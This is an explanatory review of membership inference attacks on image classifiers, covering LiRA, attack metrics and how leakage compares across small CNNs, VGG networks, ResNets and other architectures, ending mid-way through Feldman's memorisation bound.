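# Network size, architecture and privacy attacks: small convolutional networks compared with VGG networks and ResNets

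## How membership inference works and how networks differ in size

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. A network can have from a few hundred thousand to well over a hundred million parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the network gives higher probabilities to the correct labels of its training pictures. As a side effect, a trained network is usually a little more confident about those pictures than about new pictures of the same kind.

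A membership inference attack uses that difference to try to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data, usually from the model's outputs alone. Records in the training data are called members, all others are called non-members, and the network under attack is called the target model. Some networks leak much more membership information than others, and researchers disagree about whether this is due to their size, their design or how closely they fit the training data.

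### The membership game

Privacy researchers describe the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who trains the model. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave it the form that most later work follows:

1. The challenger draws a random sample of records from a population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
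3. On heads the challenger picks a record from the training sample, on tails a fresh record from the population, and hands it to the attacker with its correct label.
4. The attacker, who can query the model and knows what the population looks like, guesses "member" or "non-member". The challenger notes whether the guess matches the coin.

An attacker who never queried the model would be right half the time, because a record is equally likely to be in the training set or not, and the record alone does not show which. Any accuracy above 50% comes from the model. Researchers usually train one network on half of a data set, rather than a new one for every round, and test the attacker on every record in both halves.

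In membership inference, the attacker already has the record and learns only whether the model trained on it, so the harm depends on what the people in the training set have in common. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests how well a patient will respond to cancer immunotherapy. Everyone in its training data had cancer. If someone who has a person's blood results, such as an insurer, can confirm that the model trained on them, they learn that the person had cancer. Learning that someone was in a training set drawn from the general population may reveal nothing of interest.

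Membership inference is also a component of attacks that reconstruct training records, and auditors use it to check defences such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can change a model.

### Three attacks, from weak to strong

Most attacks start from the model's loss on a record, which is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. For classifiers, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The simplest attack, which goes back to Yeom and colleagues, applies one threshold to all records and counts any record with a loss below it as a member.

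*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a network trained on half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Using a single loss threshold, the attack guessed membership correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. Every picture in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member, so the attack could confidently identify some non-members but could not confidently identify members.

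A single loss threshold does not account for some images being harder to classify than others. Any decent network has a low loss on a clear side view of a truck, whether or not it trained on that image. For a truck half hidden behind a hedge, the loss may be low only if the network trained on that image.

A better attacker therefore sets a separate threshold for each record, using reference models (often called shadow models) to decide where to put it. The attacker trains these networks in the same way as the target, on data the attacker controls, and so knows which of them trained on the record. Suppose that half of them trained on the half-hidden truck. The attacker can put the threshold for that picture midway between the average loss in the two groups, or can train only models without the picture and compare the target's loss with their average. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10,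 the midway threshold identified 1.7% of members at a setting that mislabelled one non-member in a thousand as a member, while a single threshold for all records identified none.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, also takes account of how much the reference models vary. For each record the attacker trains some reference models with it and some without it, and collects the probability p that each gives to the correct label. Probabilities bunch up near 1 and do not follow a bell curve, so the attacker rescales them with the logit function:

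φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This stretches out the crowded end: 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The rescaled values roughly follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so the attacker can sum up each group by a mean and a variance: μ_in and σ²_in for the models that trained on the record, μ_out and σ²_out for those that did not. Finally the attacker queries the target model, rescales its answer, and computes how likely that value is under each curve:

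Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here N is the height of the normal curve at the observed value. A large Λ suggests membership, and the attacker labels a record a member if its Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test identifies more members at a given false positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio because it reduces the whole target model to its confidence on one record.

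An example with invented numbers shows what the test adds. Suppose the target model returns a rescaled confidence of 6, and therefore the same loss, for the half-hidden truck and the clear truck. For the half-hidden truck, the reference models that trained on the picture average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the others average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so the observed value is about 15 times as likely if the picture was a member. For the clear truck, the two averages are 6.5 and 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 0.9, which is next to no evidence either way.

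Carlini and colleagues added these components one at a time on CIFAR-10, again allowing one false accusation per thousand non-members. Per-record thresholds found 1.7% of members, logit scaling raised this to 1.9%, and Gaussian fits raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target model on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture raised it to 8.4%. The Gaussian fits help so much because they can estimate how often a one-in-a-thousand event happens, which a few hundred reference models are too few to measure directly.

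Training reference models takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for their main CIFAR-10 experiments. They also tested an "offline" version that uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance, and it still found 7.1% of members. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression*, use no reference models. They train a single extra model to predict, from the picture, a score that only a chosen small share of comparable non-members would exceed. The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compares the record with many random records from the population, so it stays strong with only one or two reference models.

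Reference models also have to resemble the target. Carlini and colleagues' attack worked best when both had the same architecture, but it worked almost as well when the architectures were closely related. Bertran and colleagues found that LiRA's success fell steeply when the reference models were simpler than the target. Comparing a small network with a large one under LiRA therefore requires a separate set of reference models for each, or the results will partly reflect the mismatch between the reference models and the target.

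### Scoring an attack

All the usual attack scores are based on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker identifies as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it mistakes for members. Changing the threshold to identify more members generally raises the FPR too.

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common, so random guessing scores 50%. Membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues proposed, is the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 60% is an advantage of 0.2. Attack AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and random guessing scores 0.5. It averages over every possible threshold, including ones that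 would be useless to an attacker. TPR at a low FPR is the share of members the attack identifies when the FPR is fixed at a small value, often 0.1%.

The choice of metric can determine which attack looks dangerous. Suppose two attacks are tested on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A flags 1,010 members and 10 non-members, and cannot distinguish the rest. Attack B flags 6,000 members and 5,000 non-members. If unflagged examples count as non-members, both attacks have 55% accuracy. But if the attacker tightens B's threshold until it flags only 10 non-members, it also flags only 10 members, which is no better than chance.

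| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Membership advantage | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attack AUC (straight lines between the points given) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 10.1% | 0.1% |

Attack A identifies a thousand people with near certainty, while B identifies nobody with confidence. Real attacks differ in the same way. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an attack with a single loss threshold reached 59.4% balanced accuracy, and an earlier attack with a separate threshold for each record reached 59.1%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the first found 0.0% of members and the second found 1.3%.

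For this reason, most recent work reports TPR at a low FPR. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also connects this measure to European data protection law, where the test is whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out. Many older comparisons of architectures report only accuracy or AUC, so their rankings may not hold for the most exposed records.

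Even a low FPR can flatter an attack when members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, judge attacks by precision, the share of accusations that are correct. If a fraction p of the people the attacker asks about are members, then

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

LiRA's result of 8.4% TPR at 0.1% FPR gives a precision of 99% when half the candidates are members, 90% when one in ten is, and only 46% when one in a hundred is. Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, so they regard most published attacks as a weak threat in realistic conditions. Their objection is stronger for an attacker who searches a large population than for one who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person was in the data.

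### Capacity and overfitting

A network's capacity is how complex a function it can fit. Researchers can't measure capacity directly, so they usually approximate it by the number of parameters. This approximation is rough because two networks with the same number of parameters may connect them quite differently.

A network overfits when it fits its training data much better than new data. Two measures of overfitting are the accuracy gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, and the loss gap, which is test loss minus training loss. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on pictures the network never trained on. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, report both gaps for several networks on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. A 4-layer network classified 64.1%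 of its training pictures and 47.8% of the test pictures correctly, an accuracy gap of 16.2 points, and had a loss gap of 0.90. Two larger networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, both classified 99.98% of the training pictures correctly. VGG-11 had the slightly larger accuracy gap (38.0 points against 37.6) and ResNet-18 had the larger loss gap (1.68 against 1.59), so the two measures can rank networks differently.

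A network with enough capacity to overfit does not always do so. On CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many pictures per class as CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 had an accuracy gap of only 10.9 points, with practically the same number of parameters. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) starts from the related puzzle that networks with far more parameters than they need can fit every training record and still do well on new data. Memorisation is a narrower concept than overfitting. A model has memorised a record if it gets that record right only because the record was in its training data, so a model with a modest average gap may still have memorised a few odd pictures completely.

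### The networks and their sizes

All the networks compared here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a new map, or channel, of where its pattern occurs. A 3×3 filter needs nine weights for every incoming channel, so a layer with 64 channels in and 128 out has 9 × 64 × 128 weights, about 74,000. A fully connected layer links every input to every output, which can require far more weights.

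A plain CNN is a short stack of convolutional layers, with pooling steps in between that shrink the feature maps, followed by one or more fully connected layers. There is no standard version. A CNN with three 3×3 convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 128 channels and a single fully connected layer for 100 classes has about 0.3 million parameters on CIFAR-sized images, two thirds of them in the fully connected layer.

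MobileNet is a family of networks for phones. It uses fewer weights by splitting each convolution into one 3×3 filter per channel, followed by a 1×1 convolution that mixes the channels. With 128 channels in and out, an ordinary 3×3 layer has about 147,000 weights and the split version about 17,500. MobileNetV2 has roughly 3.5 million parameters.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG, a deep version of the plain convolutional design. VGG networks have 8 to 16 convolutional layers, nearly all with 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 patch of the image as one layer of 7×7 filters, but use 27C² weights instead of 49C², where C is the number of channels. The networks are still very large, with 133 million parameters for VGG-11, 138 million for VGG-16 and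 144 million for VGG-19.

A ResNet (residual network) has shortcuts that add the input of each block of two or three layers to the block's output, so the block only has to compute a correction. This makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million. ResNet-50 keeps its count down with "bottleneck" blocks, in which one 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before the 3×3 layer and another restores it afterwards.

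Wide ResNet keeps the shortcuts and puts more channels in each layer. Model names give depth and then width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found in *Wide Residual Networks* that networks with similar parameter counts reached similar accuracy on ImageNet, even when one was twice as deep as the other. ImageNet is a benchmark with 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes.

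DenseNet uses shortcuts more extensively than ResNet. Each layer in a block receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in that block, so it needs to add only a few new channels. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers but only about 8 million parameters.

| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN (example above) | 4 | 0.3 |
| WRN-28-2 | 28 | 1.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3.5 |
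| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.6 |
| WRN-28-10 | 28 | 36.5 |
| WRN-50-2 | 50 | 68.9 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 133 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 |

A network's depth is a poor guide to how many parameters it has. VGG-16 has a third as many layers as ResNet-50 but more than five times the parameters. WRN-28-10 has about 24 times as many parameters as WRN-28-2, though they are equally deep. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), a master's thesis, counts the parameters in VGG-16 layer by layer. The thirteen convolutional layers have only 14.7 million in total. The first fully connected layer has 102.8 million, three quarters of the network's total, because it links 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs. ResNets avoid such a large layer by averaging each channel down to a single number before their final layer.

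The large VGG parameter counts are for ImageNet images, which are 224 pixels on a side. Most privacy experiments use CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels on a side, so VGG's pooling layers leave only 512 inputs to the fully connected layers instead of 25,088. The convolutional layers of VGG-11 have 9.2 million parameters. Many CIFAR versions add only one small output layer, which makes VGG-11 slightly smaller than ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. A version that keeps the two layers of 4,096 units has about 28 million. When a paper reports an attack on "VGG-11" without giving the parameter count, the network may be either version.

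## Small convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet under the same attacks

In May 2026 Chen and colleagues published a comparison of a small CNN, a VGG network and three ResNets, using the same pictures, training recipe and attacks for each. The attacks did much worse on the small CNN than on the other four networks, and about equally well on those four.

### Five networks on CIFAR-100

Chen and colleagues divided the data into two parts with no images in common. One part supplied the target network's training and test images, and the attacker could use the other to train reference models and set thresholds. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and they changed one factor at a time. To compare architectures, they replaced the ResNet-18 with a 4-layer CNN, VGG-11, ResNet-34 (about 21 million parameters) or ResNet-50. They trained every network from scratch and ran 14 attacks on its final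 version.

The attack with the highest balanced accuracy on all five networks uses modified entropy, a score that Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal devised. Ordinary entropy measures how widely a network spreads its probabilities over the labels, so it is low whenever the network is sure of its answer, right or wrong. Modified entropy is low only when the network is sure of the correct label. If p_y is the probability of the correct label and p_i the probability of another label i, the score is

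−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i)

With only two labels, a network that gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 scores 0.0002, and a network that gives it 0.01 scores 9.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.056 in both cases. The attacker counts a picture as a member if its score is below a threshold for its class. Chen and colleagues chose these thresholds using the true membership labels, as an auditor looking for the worst case can, so the results are an upper limit for this attack.

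| Network | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy of the attack (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer CNN | 64.06 | 47.8 | 65.2 | 3.3 |
| VGG-11 | 99.98 | 61.9 | 82.0 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.98 | 62.3 | 82.0 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 99.99 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98 | 61.9 | 82.3 | 8.0 |

The attack's balanced accuracy is 17 points higher on ResNet-18 than on the 4-layer CNN, and its membership advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.64. Balanced accuracy changes little beyond ResNet-18. It is only 0.3 points higher on ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 and nearly three times as many layers. On VGG-11, which has no shortcuts, it is within 0.1 points of the ResNet-18 result. The attack scores highest on ResNet-34, which has the largest accuracy gap of the five networks but is neither the largest nor the deepest.

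At a 0.1% false positive rate, the 4-layer CNN is again the least exposed, but the order of the other four networks changes, and ResNet-34 has the lowest rate among them. The differences among these four are probably noise. Every test accuracy that Chen and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests a test set of 5,000 pictures. A 0.1% false positive rate would allow only five non-members to be misclassified as members, so one or two unusual pictures can shift the threshold considerably. Chen and colleagues also don't report how results vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to know whether ResNet-34 (7.1%) and ResNet-18 (8.9%) really differ. The small CNN's 3.3% is further from the rest.

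Thirteen of the 14 attacks were less accurate on the 4-layer CNN than on any of the four larger networks. The exception was Merlin, which adds a little noise to a picture and checks whether the loss goes up. It was at most 7 points better than guessing on any of the five networks. The order of the four larger networks depends on the attack. RMIA's balanced accuracy was highest on VGG-11 (77.3%) and lowest on ResNet-50 (72.8%), while LiRA's was between 74.2% and 75.1% on all four.

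LiRA did surprisingly badly in this benchmark. Against ResNet-18, it identified 2.5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the simpler modified-entropy attack identified 8.9%. Chen and colleagues trained five reference models, compared with Carlini and colleagues' 256, and five are too few to estimate how confidence in a single picture varies between models. The table's figures for LiRA, the strongest known type of attack, are therefore likely to be too low for every network.

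A real attacker does not have the true membership labels and must set thresholds on reference models. With thresholds set this way, the modified-entropy attack fell from 65.2% to 60.3% on the 4-layer CNN but only from 82.0% to 80.3% on ResNet-18, which widened the gap between the two networks from 17 points to 20. Some older attacks barely worked on the small network. One that trains a classifier on the outputs of reference models reached 51.2%, against 63.0% on ResNet-18. An auditor who ran only that attack would have judged the 4-layer CNN safe, although the modified-entropy attack shows that it leaks.

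The networks differ most when the attacker wants to show that a picture was not in the training set. Chen and colleagues also measured the share of non-members that an attack can identify while mislabelling only 0.1% of members as non-members. An attack using modified entropy identified 12% of non-members for the 4-layer CNN and between 61% and 67% for the larger networks. The larger networks classify practically all of their training pictures correctly, so a picture they misclassify is almost certainly not one of them. The 4-layer CNN misclassifies 36% of its own training pictures, so its errors are only weak evidence that a picture was not in the training set.

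The main difficulty in reading the table as a result about size is that the small network did not finish learning its training set. It is also a much worse classifier than the larger networks, with 48% test accuracy against about 62%. Chen and colleagues found that after 40 of its 200 passes through the data, ResNet-18 classified 64.0% of the training pictures and 48.1% of the test pictures correctly, almost exactly the figures for the finished 4-layer CNN. The small network might leak less because it has fewer parameters, or because, like a larger network stopped early, it has not finished learning the training set.

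### A small DenseNet against ResNet-18

A small network that does fit its training data avoids this problem. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) compares a slim DenseNet of about 0.77 million parameters with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million on CIFAR-10. Both classified more than 99% of their training images correctly. The paper's attacks apply a threshold to the loss or to the entropy of the target model's output and need no reference models.

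| | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 0.77 | 11.2 |
| Training accuracy | 99.97% | 99.26% |
| Test accuracy | 87.9% | 82.8% |
| Attack AUC | 0.603 | 0.645 |
| Membership advantage | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The larger network leaked more, as in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, but here it was also the worse classifier. Khalil and colleagues take its larger accuracy gap, 16.5 points against 12.1, as a sign of overfitting. That is reasonable, but the networks differ in size, design and how well they classify new pictures, so the extra leakage cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

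The difference is also modest compared with the effect of training choices on a single network. When Khalil and colleagues trained the same DenseNet with weight decay and dropout, the attack AUC fell to 0.560 and test accuracy rose to 91.8%. When they used label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened target probabilities, the AUC rose to 0.673, and the small DenseNet leaked more than the ResNet-18 had.

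Khalil and colleagues' ResNet-18 was also weak for its type. It reached 82.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.1% for Chen and colleagues' ResNet-18 and 89.5% for the one in *LeakBoost* (2026). A better training recipe would probably have narrowed the accuracy gap, and with it some of the difference in attack success. Khalil and colleagues did not measure the true positive rate at a low false positive rate for the two networks, so their comparison covers average leakage but does not show which network exposes its most vulnerable records more.

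### Comparisons from 2018 to 2022

In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) compared VGG-16 with ResNet-101 on ImageNet, which was much larger than the data sets in most earlier attacks. ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters, a third as many as VGG-16. The researchers split the ImageNet training images in half, held back 50 images per class from one half as non-members, and trained on the rest of that half, about 590,000 images.

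They used two attacks. The simpler one counts a picture as a member if the network classifies it correctly. When members and non-members are equally common, its accuracy depends only on the accuracy gap:

attack accuracy = 50% + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

The other attack applies the best possible single threshold to the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues repeated both attacks for three levels of data augmentation, which randomly alters each picture every time the network trains on it.

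| Augmentation | VGG-16, correct answer | VGG-16, loss threshold | ResNet-101, correct answer | ResNet-101, loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 90.8% | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| Mirroring and shifts of up to 5 pixels | 71.3% | 79.5% | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| Mirroring and unrestricted random crops | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 68.0% |

Without augmentation, VGG-16 and ResNet-101 are almost equally exposed. VGG-16 leaks slightly more with mild augmentation, and ResNet-101 leaks 3.7 points more with strong augmentation. Sablayrolles and colleagues found the same reversal when they attacked networks whose final layer was missing, by training a new one on public pictures. ResNet-101 was more exposed under strong augmentation (60.8% against 58.5%) and less exposed otherwise. Augmentation affected leakage far more than the choice of network did, lowering the success of the loss-threshold attack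 by 22 points on ResNet-101 and 26 on VGG-16.

They also tested for leakage from a whole group of pictures by mixing some of ImageNet's validation pictures into the training data and checking whether the network's confidence on the validation set differed from its confidence on the test set. With five of these pictures per class, the test gave a p-value of 0.014 for VGG-16 and 0.068 for ResNet-18, so at the usual 5% level it detected the leak only in VGG-16, the larger network. With ten pictures per class, it detected the leak in both.

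In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) attacked already trained AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet models that Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr had used in a 2019 study of attacks on deep networks. AlexNet is a plain convolutional network from 2012 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Rezaei and Liu gave the attacker unusual help by providing the true membership status of up to 80% of the records to train an attack model. They then tested that model on the remaining records, and separately on those that the target had classified correctly.

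| Data and network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Balanced accuracy of the attack | The same, on correctly classified pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 92.5% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 95.8% | 74.1% | 61.7% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 99.98% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 91.8% | 77.2% | 57.4% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.4% | 93.9% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
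| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 100.0% | 95.5% | 56.1% | 54.0% |

In Rezaei and Liu's tests, AlexNet, a plain, older network, leaked the most on both data sets, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found for their 4-layer CNN. AlexNet correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-100 training images but fewer than half of the new ones, so a wrong answer was a strong sign that an image was not in the training set. When Rezaei and Liu excluded the wrong answers, DenseNet leaked the most on both data sets.

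DenseNet's results are hard to explain by the accuracy gap alone. On CIFAR-100 it had a smaller gap than ResNet (17 points against 22), yet the attack did 5 points better on it. The same happened on CIFAR-10. This evidence is weak, because Rezaei and Liu report a spread of 6 to 8 points around each CIFAR-100 result. But an attack that uses the size of the loss gradients, and so needs access to the network's parameters, also did better on DenseNet. On correctly classified CIFAR-100 pictures, its balanced accuracy was 70% on DenseNet (with a false positive rate of 8%), 58% on AlexNet and 53% on ResNet.

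Rezaei and Liu concluded that an attack with both high accuracy and few false positives was out of reach, since their confidence-based attacks wrongly labelled between 39% and 87% of non-members as members in the six cases in the table. A year later, Carlini and colleagues overturned the part of this conclusion that matters most to individuals. They showed with LiRA that an attacker who makes no guess about most records can identify a minority of members with very few errors. Rezaei and Liu's ranking of the networks has no such follow-up, and their figures do not show which network exposes the most records at a low false positive rate.

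*ML-Doctor* (2021) tested a wider range of designs: a simple CNN, AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-18 and Xception, which uses depthwise separable convolutions similar to MobileNet's. It ran membership inference and three other kinds of privacy attack. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that the complexity of the data set and the degree of overfitting largely determine how well the attacks work.

In a follow-up, *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) used nine attacks on six data sets to compare MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, with VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They trained each network on only 10,000 pictures, for 100 passes and, in the main experiments, without augmentation. All four networks learned every training picture, but their test accuracy averaged just 69% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100. This heavy overfitting made them easy to attack. On CIFAR-100 the best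 attacks were right about 98% of the time on average, which leaves almost no room for one architecture to look more vulnerable than another.

On CIFAR-10, attack success did differ between the networks. The strongest attack trains a small classifier on the target's probabilities and on whether its answer is correct, and it averaged 82.5% over the four networks. He and colleagues report its success on VGG-11 by class, and the ten classes average 78.6%. On MobileNetV2 its success rose to 78.3% after 60 passes through the data and then levelled off. For the four-network average to be 82.5%, the two ResNets must have averaged about 87%. He and colleagues found two related attacks that see only the probabilities almost equally strong. The one that uses the three highest probabilities was right 85.0% of the time on ResNet-18, and the one that uses all of them was right 76.0% of the time on VGG-11.

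MobileNetV2 and VGG-11 leaked about the same amount, and both leaked less than the ResNets, although MobileNetV2 has less than half as many parameters as VGG-11 for pictures of this size. Unlike Chen and colleagues' 4-layer CNN, MobileNetV2 could learn its whole training set, and it was not clearly the safest network.

### More small networks in 2025

Newer work that includes small networks supports a large jump in leakage at the bottom of the size range. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (2025) compared a shallow CNN with WRN-28-2 and tracked how the exposure of individual training records changed during training. All of its measures rose from the CNN to WRN-28-2, whether the attacker used LiRA or the older, weaker method of training a classifier on the outputs of reference models. WRN-28-2 has only about 1.5 million parameters, fewer than MobileNetV2, so much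 of the rise in leakage can occur among networks that are small by the standards of VGG and ResNet.

Above that range, the differences shrink again. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) applied a new attack to several networks, including VGG-16, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. The overall scores for two of these three were 92.5% and 92.7% on CIFAR-100, and 70.3% and 72.7% on CIFAR-10. Scores differed by at least 20 points between the data sets, but by at most 2.4 points between the two networks.

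Two networks with similar scores may expose different people. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), which tested MobileNetV2 and VGG-16 among others, found that attacks with similar overall success can identify quite different members of the same training set. Two architectures that score alike under one attack may therefore score differently under another, as Chen and colleagues found for their larger networks when they switched from LiRA to RMIA.

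### Where the rankings conflict

The most consistent finding across the comparisons is that a shallow CNN that has not learned its training set leaks less than any larger network that has, under any of the usual attacks. The size of the difference is much less certain, because it depends on how far the small network was from a complete fit.

The three studies disagree about whether VGG or ResNet leaks more. Chen and colleagues found that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 leaked about equally on CIFAR-100. He and colleagues' figures suggest that ResNet-18 leaked more than VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and Sablayrolles and colleagues found that augmentation determined whether VGG-16 or ResNet-101 leaked more. Differences in training could explain the disagreement. He and colleagues used 10,000 training pictures and no augmentation, while Sablayrolles and colleagues used more than fifty times as many pictures and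 varied the augmentation. The network with more parameters did not consistently leak more in any of the three studies. Sablayrolles and colleagues' VGG-16 had three times the parameters of their ResNet-101 but was never more than about 2 points easier to attack.

The largest conflict concerns plain networks such as AlexNet, and the training results in *LeakBoost* help to explain it. Its AlexNet correctly classified only 73.9% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures, compared with 92.5% for Rezaei and Liu's. An attack that counts every correctly classified picture as a member would be right 74% of the time on Rezaei and Liu's AlexNet, 61% on their ResNet and 59% on their DenseNet. On the networks in *LeakBoost*, it would be right 67% of the time on AlexNet, 69% on ResNet-18 and 64% on DenseNet. AlexNet is clearly the most exposed of Rezaei and Liu's networks but falls between the other two in *LeakBoost*,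 although the data set is the same.

The ResNets in the two papers differ just as much in test accuracy. Rezaei and Liu's classified 74.1% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly, and the ResNet-18 in *LeakBoost* classified 59.9% correctly. This 14-point gap is about as large as the one between Chen and colleagues' 4-layer CNN and their ResNet-18.

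## The view that capacity itself raises the risk

Small CNNs that cannot learn all their training pictures leak less than the VGG networks and ResNets that can, and some researchers think the difference in capacity is a direct cause. A network with more capacity than it needs to learn the general pattern has room to store the answers for individual records, and an attacker can detect which ones it stored. Extra capacity would therefore be a privacy risk even in a network that does well on new data. The best support for this view comes from a proof for linear regression by Tan and colleagues and from the audit of medical models that Knolle and colleagues published in *Nature* in June 2026.

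### Room for records that no rule covers

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training pictures random labels and found that ordinary image classifiers could still fit them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that such classifiers get over 90% of the ImageNet training pictures right even when every label is random. One picture's random label gives no clue to another's, so the network must have memorized the labels. This makes it easy to attack. With ten classes, a network that has learned all its random labels correctly classifies every member and about a tenth of non-members. If the two groups are the same size, an attacker who counts every correctly classified picture as a member is right 95% of the time.

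Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured the capacity this requires by training a CNN with three convolutional layers at eight widths, on between one sixteenth and all of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. With the true labels, networks over a broad range of widths could fit the pictures. With random labels, the width a network needed grew roughly as the number of pictures to the power 0.4. The parameter count of a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so doubling the number of randomly labelled pictures requires about 1.7 times as many parameters. A small network can therefore have enough capacity to fit the true labels but too little to fit random ones.

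Attri and Guth also trained 20 copies of one network on the same random labels, from different starting weights. The copies came to agree on the training images, but on other images they grew more confident while contradicting one another. LiRA relies on a similar contrast between a model's training records and other records.

Feldman argues that a good classifier stores the labels of unusual examples, even though real labels are not random and practitioners use regularisation to prevent this, because it helps to classify rare kinds of picture. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species, or birds shown close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a pattern that statisticians call a long tail. In a training set of n pictures, some rare subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation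 makes up about 1/n of all pictures, it will probably turn up again, and a classifier that stored the label of its single example will do better on the next one. If it is far rarer, storing the label gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so the classifier does best to store the label in both.

Feldman turned this into a lower bound on the error of any learning method:

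error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the classifier gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

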